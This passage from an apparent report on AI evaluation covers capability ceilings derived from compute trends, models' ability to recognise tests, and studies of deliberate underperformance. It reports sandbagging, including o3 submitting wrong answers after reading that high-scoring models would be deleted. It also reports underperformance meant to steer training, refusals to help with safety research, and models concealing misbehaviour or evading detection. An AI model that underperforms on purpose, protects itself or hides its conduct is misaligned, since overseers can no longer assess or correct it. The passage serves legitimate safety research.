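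A developer can make a similar argument from compute, the amount of computation used in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that tripling the compute has always doubled the time horizon, and that every model so far has landed within a factor of 1.5 of that trend. If a model has a horizon of 10 hours and its successor uses nine times the compute, the trend predicts 40 hours for the successor, and a cautious ceiling would be 60. If the successor scored only 12 hours, the developer would have good reason to look for poor elicitation or sandbagging.

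This is the only one of the three ceilings that doesn't depend on how the new model behaves in a test. It still depends on how earlier models behaved, because each point on the trend is a test score and therefore only a lower bound on what that model could do. If testers had brought out only half of what the earlier models could do, the corrected trend would give 80 hours instead of 40, and the ceiling would rise from 60 to 120.

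Extrapolation also assumes that the relationship between compute and ability will stay the same. That assumption can fail when a new training method produces a particular skill without much extra compute, or when someone gives a finished model better tools. The research model in the July attack, which was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, may be an example. There is no known formula for a model's skill at breaking out of a sandbox, as there is for the compute needed to factor a number.

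### Models that recognise a test

Conditional underperformance requires a model to distinguish tests from real use, and current models are fairly good at this. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them to tell the two apart. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. For each of the three companies with several closed models in the study, the newest model scored highest.

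These scores are also lower bounds, because Li and colleagues had to assume that the models answered honestly. They depend on the choice of transcripts too. In a smaller comparison, six models rated transcripts that all came from real use. All six rated those written by Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like, and which model had written a transcript accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in the ratings.

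Models also show signs of recognising tests when nobody asks. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) reports that researchers found internal signs of this recognition in about 26 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, and in under 1 per cent of real conversations with Claude. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models extremely rarely mention being tested, and treats the frequency of such remarks as only a lower bound on awareness.

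Whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened models' internal sense of being tested. This changed the models' behaviour on safety tests, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested, and another in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. Most of this work tests whether models behave better when watched, so it is weaker evidence that they hide skills, which would make a capability score too low.

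Some evaluators already withhold a verdict when a model appears to recognise the test. *A Calibrated Instrument* mentions one outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment for this reason.

### What ordinary models have done

The large, reliable gaps in these experiments come from models that researchers trained to hide an ability. Ordinary models have also underperformed deliberately, but mostly in situations that researchers designed to give them a reason. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test and found a note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. It worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing set of answers, although nobody had told it to protect itself.

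Jang and colleagues looked for something similar in 12 leading models. They left files in the models' working environment describing the training the models were supposedly in. When the files gave full information, an AI judge classed 23.3 per cent of responses as underperforming to influence training, compared with 17.9 per cent when the files gave the least. The researchers conclude that current models don't underperform like this spontaneously, since many reasoned about the training without acting on it. That is a reasonable conclusion, but it depends on treating the files as a prompt, and a model in real use may come across such files in a company's own systems.

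According to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 report found that models could sometimes sandbag when asked to but had not been seen trying it unprompted. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research and found no confirmed instances, although two of the models often refused to take part.

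Tests often miss abilities that ordinary models are not trying to hide. Greenblatt and colleagues cite work showing that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, and that many methods for removing dangerous knowledge only make it harder to reach. A developer who used such a method and then found no dangerous knowledge in tests could choose containment that is too weak.

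A lack of evidence of deliberate concealment is hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice anything worse. METR says it could become more concerned if future models showed far fewer of these tendencies, because the models might have learned to avoid detection.
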